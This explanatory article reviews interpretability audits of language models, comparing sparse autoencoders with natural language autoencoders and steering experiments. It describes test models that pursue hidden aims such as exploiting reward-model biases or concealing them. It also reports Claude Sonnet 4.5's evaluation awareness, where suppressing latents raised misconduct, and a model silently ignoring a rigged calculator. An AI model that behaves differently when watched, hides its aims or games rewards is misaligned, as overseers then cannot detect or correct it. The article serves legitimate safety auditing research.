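One such test used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two language models. The first receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. An NLA works on the same principle as an SAE, but it produces text instead of a list of latent values, so nobody has to label anything afterwards. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained reached an explained variance of 0.6 to 0.8.

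They tested the NLA on the model that exploits supposed biases of reward models, which was also used in the earlier comparison of training texts. They chose an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it lacked knowledge of the original study of this test model. To succeed, the agent had to identify the model's aim, not just habits such as adding chocolate to recipes.

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the test model's training data succeeded in 12 to 15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help in any combination of tools. The SAE was trained on generic text and had latents for single habits but none for the aim behind them. An agent that sees only a latent for chocolate in recipes learns little more than it could from reading the recipe.

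The NLA's success rate is still low. An auditor who ran the agent repeatedly would get about seven wrong reports for each right one and would need a way to tell them apart. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of habits the agents found. It mainly helped them connect a habit they had already noticed to the idea of reward-model bias.

Searching the training data could work better than any internal tool. Agents that could search only the part of the data containing the invented documents often searched for "reward model" and found them almost immediately. Agents with access to all of the data did worse because they assumed the problem came from a later stage of training and mostly searched there. An outside auditor usually has none of this data, so the comparison without it is more relevant to her.

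The grading may have favoured the NLA somewhat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an earlier grading scheme scored reports too low when they established the aim from the model's activations, so they added a rule to credit this evidence. Two of them then graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the scheme until the automatic grader agreed with their grades. SAE evidence of this kind would also have earned credit, but the SAE produced none.

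### What the newer instrument inherits

An NLA has no dictionary size or sparsity penalty, but it depends on a choice of layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both the NLA and the SAE just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a latent for reward-model bias. They also trained NLAs two thirds of the way through the model, the depth they used for their other NLAs, and the output of these mentioned specific biases but never reward models. An auditor who followed their usual practice without the earlier research would therefore probably have chosen a layer where the NLA did not reveal the aim.

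The first model in an NLA also has to learn what a description looks like before the main training. The researchers taught it with summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a text. The style of the summaries persisted through the rest of training, and the researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases. Auditors should therefore be aware that words like "expecting" or "planning" in a description may reflect Opus 4.5's writing habits rather than the audited model's processing.

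NLAs also invent details. In one case, the description produced for a text about Korean historical records named a source the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. These findings concern claims that anyone can check against the input text, which is not possible for claims about the model's hidden reasoning.

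SAEs are much less able than NLAs to add information that isn't in the activation, because an SAE's encoder computes a weighted sum, while an NLA uses a language model. SAEs also take far less compute to run. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, while an SAE could monitor a whole training run.

### Tracing a known behaviour to a latent

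Developers often face a different task, which is to explain misbehaviour they already know about. In 2025, OpenAI researchers studied a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and then began to behave badly in unrelated conversations. They first compared latents before and after the harmful training, and steered with those that had changed most. This comparison requires two closely related models, and a latent can change a great deal without causing the behaviour.

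Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, replaced the first step with a method that needs only the misbehaving model. They sampled pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts and estimated how much each latent's direction contributed to each answer. For one token, the estimate is

δ = −(**g** · **d**) × ((**x** − **x̄**) · **d**)

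where **x** is the activation, **x̄** the average activation and **d** the latent's direction. The gradient **g** describes how the model's loss on the answer changes as the activation changes, and a lower loss means that the answer is more likely.

Suppose the activation has 3 units of a direction and the average is 1. If each extra unit lowers the loss on the bad answer by 0.2, then **g** · **d** is −0.2, and replacing the 3 units with the average would raise that loss by about δ = 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The direction therefore seems to make the bad answer more likely. If each extra unit raises the loss on the good answer by 0.1, δ for that answer is −0.2. The latent's score for this token is the difference, 0.4 − (−0.2) = 0.6. The researchers averaged these scores over tokens, prompts and pairs. The estimate is poor when the gradient changes a lot between 1 and 3 units.

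The researchers used 35 pairs of answers for the model trained on health information, and 148 pairs for another model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. For each model, they steered with the 100 highest-scoring latents. Compared with the 100 latents chosen by the older method, more of these changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The researchers also compared the effects with those of random latents.

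The same latent scored highest in both cases. Steering an ordinary model with it increased misalignment by 53% in the first test and undesirable endorsement of users' beliefs by 40% in the second. GPT-5 described the texts on which this latent is most active as long political arguments and emotionally charged commentary, but described the steered answers as provocative and aggressive. An auditor who read only the first description might have dismissed the latent as being about politics.

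This is some of the better evidence that SAEs can contribute to an investigation, because steering tests the result separately. However, the method does not use the SAE's encoder. It measures how much of each direction an activation contains, so no latent has to fire and the detection limit does not matter. The dictionary is a list of candidate directions, typically about two million, and the method can miss a cause that has no direction on the list.

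### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes what the company believes was the first audit of a leading model's internals before release. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version saved partway through the later stages of training. They checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity were stable in other versions, then compared its latents in an early version with those in the final model.

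On tests designed to tempt the model into misconduct, several of the latents that had grown the most were related to fake or fictional content. One, labelled "fake or suspicious content", had grown the most on two of the four sets of tests and ranked third and fifth on the other two. On one set, the researchers measured latents only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the increase there.

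The label doesn't mention evaluations, so Anthropic needed more evidence to connect the latent to evaluation awareness. Some came from a method that uses no dictionary and exaggerates the differences between two models' next-token predictions. Exaggerating the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, made the model say more often, and earlier in its answers, that it was being tested.

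The researchers then steered the model away from ten SAE latents related to fiction, fakery or simulation. They also tried four directions from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. Without steering, the model mentioned being tested in over 80% of 100 scenarios and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions reduced these remarks, and suppressing some raised the rate of misconduct to as much as 8 or 9%. Ten random latents, suppressed at the same strength as the chosen latents, produced no misconduct.

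The random latents are a good control for the SAE latents, but a weaker one for the directions derived from contrasting prompts, which had different strengths. The researchers also adjusted the steering strength by hand to get visible effects without making the model incoherent. Results varied between tests. Misconduct rose by only a few percent in a set of research sabotage scenarios, and not at all in scenarios about financial crime, where the model had mentioned being tested only 10% of the time.

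Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" latent could also have made the model less wary generally. It promotes words such as "fraud", and a model less alert to fraud might go along with fraud more readily, whether or not it thinks the situation is real. Anthropic acknowledges that its directions might mix evaluation awareness with good behaviour. The contrasting prompts are useful here because they mention neither fraud nor ethics. One of them also increased several kinds of worrying behaviour in longer simulated conversations.

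The latents were much less successful at predicting behaviour without steering. Anthropic sampled 1,000 answers from the early version and tried to separate good answers from bad with the four latents it had singled out. Among answers that did not mention a test, the latents did only slightly better than chance. They may influence the behaviour, but an auditor who used their values to decide which transcripts were safe would make many mistakes.

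The card also reports that no latents for deception or secrecy appeared in the comparison, and rightly warns that this doesn't rule out strategic deception. The comparison was designed to find changes between the two versions, so a deception latent that was equally active in both would not have appeared, even if it fired often.

### Evidence in later system cards

Anthropic again used SAE latents as one of several tools in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to the model's card, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators, but had limited effects on other tests. For Claude Mythos Preview, the latents' labels included "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*,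 Anthropic used gradients to identify the latents that mattered causally, an approach similar to OpenAI's.

In one investigation of Opus 4.6, researchers used latents to confirm a finding from another instrument. They gave the model a sum with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. An NLA suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it instead of the calculator. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that a map of how latents influence one another supported this. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than the calculator's result did.

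NLAs have since given Anthropic a more direct way to look for evaluation awareness. They showed signs of it in 16% of transcripts from a destructive-coding test, in which the model never mentioned being tested, and in under 1% of real Claude.ai conversations. To check this measure, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, which tended to lower it. They also steered the model toward or away from evaluation awareness, and the measure moved in the expected direction. They don't claim the percentages are accurate. In a blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it was being tested, apparently because the researchers read only 50 tokens of each long answer.

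### Which text to read

The choice of tokens can also determine whether an SAE shows anything. In a 2026 forum post, an independent researcher compared 3,573 pairs of answers from a public test model, one that hid the model's aim and one that admitted it. The researcher averaged the activations over each answer and passed the average through an SAE. Of 65,536 latents, 43 reportedly differed between the two kinds of answer by more than chance would explain, after a strict correction for testing so many. The effect disappeared when the average covered the whole conversation, as expected, because both answers in a pair follow the same prompt and including it dilutes the difference.

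The result is weaker evidence about concealment than it might seem. One latent responded to praise such as "excellent question", and another to stock phrases about being an AI model. When the researcher repeated the comparison on the ordinary Llama model, which has no hidden aim, some of the differences remained. In that model, they can only come from the wording of the answers. Other latents differed almost only in the test model, so they are better candidates for something it learned.

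Averaging over an answer's tokens causes another problem if the SAE was trained on single tokens. Suppose a latent fires only when its signal exceeds 0.5, and one token in ten has a signal of 2 while the others have none. The average signal is 0.2, so the latent's activation is zero for the whole answer, although it would have fired strongly on a tenth of the tokens.

Training the SAE on averages avoids this mismatch. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an SAE trained on activations averaged over one turn of a conversation. The practical reason for averaging was that even a short transcript can produce thousands of readings from an ordinary SAE, many of them about grammar or particular words. In one example, a model was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and answered 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest latents were about arithmetic and digits, while the new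 SAE's strongest latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

A language model judged the averaged latents to be the better complete description of a turn in 77% of comparisons. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded in 74% of cases with the averaged latents and 95% with ordinary latents, which often identify specific phrases. An auditor might use averaged latents to decide which turns deserve attention and ordinary ones to find the relevant words. These results are preliminary, come from a small model, and don't include a test on a hidden behaviour.

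### Planted behaviours and natural ones

A weakness of tests with known answers is that a planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by itself. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 61 small models and three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food. The researchers used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often.

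Szablewski and colleagues found that the success of four interpretability tools varied greatly with the training method. Behaviours were often harder to detect when the researchers worked them into the model's original training than when they added them afterwards. The four tools did not include SAEs, which the researchers left out of the main results because they found little valid signal from them. The results suggest that a tool's score on one set of test models is weak evidence of how it will do on another. The models had only about a billion parameters, however, so the findings may not apply to larger ones.

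Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary models rather than planting it. The prompts came mostly from real users, and the researchers investigated each case by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers about a short piece of code that returns random numbers from 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 answers, so the misleading names had apparently caused the error.

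They turned such experiments into claims that a certain edit would change the behaviour, half of them true and half false. A language model, the predictor, read the original transcript and estimated how likely each claim was to be true. It could also consult an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle up to five times. None of these tools improved its estimates. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the SAE changed the predictor's AUROC by between −0.005 and +0.004, depending on the settings, which is indistinguishable from zero. Predictors from three companies gave similar results, so the lack of improvement is unlikely to be due to a weak predictor.

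Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours differ from natural ones because they often put something into the activations that has no source in the prompt, such as a secret word, and an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, like the names "max" and "min". An SAE may have latents for those names and for the mistake, but its list of active latents doesn't show that the names caused the mistake.

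They contrast their result with tests on planted behaviours, where they say the same kinds of tools clearly helped. For SAEs, the contrast is weaker than this suggests, because SAEs added little in AuditBench and nothing reliable in the NLA audit. SAEs did help with the reward-model test model when their training text included the invented documents.

The study allowed the predictor to read activations but not to change them, because an intervention would come too close to running the experiment. It therefore didn't test selecting latents and then steering with them, the method that produced the best evidence at OpenAI and in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. The behaviours it covered also had causes that an edit to the prompt can reveal. A hidden aim may have no such cause, and auditors would most want an internal tool in that case.

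Karvonen and colleagues also question the usual argument for using SAEs in discovery, that auditors need internal tools to suggest hypotheses. They took four cases in which an NLA had pointed to a cause, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for five guesses. The reported cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts in every case. However, someone had already noticed these behaviours. Guessing is much harder when the model seems normal and the auditor has no odd behaviour to describe.

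### One dictionary at a time

The main results in these studies each rely on one dictionary per model. If that dictionary lacks the right latents, a negative result may reflect its size, training text or seed more than SAEs in general. This would explain any one failure well, but it is less convincing for all of them, because SAEs failed to help with dictionaries from Goodfire, Anthropic and Google, on models from three developers. These dictionaries could still share a weakness, such as training text that contains little about the behaviours in question.

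The positive findings also depend on a single dictionary, but to different degrees. If steering along a direction makes Sonnet 4.5 misbehave, that remains true of the model even if another SAE would never have found the direction. The ranking of latents that grew during training depends more on the dictionary. A larger one might have split "fake or suspicious content" into several latents, with none in the top ten, and Anthropic's researchers might then have had less reason to focus their audit on evaluation awareness.
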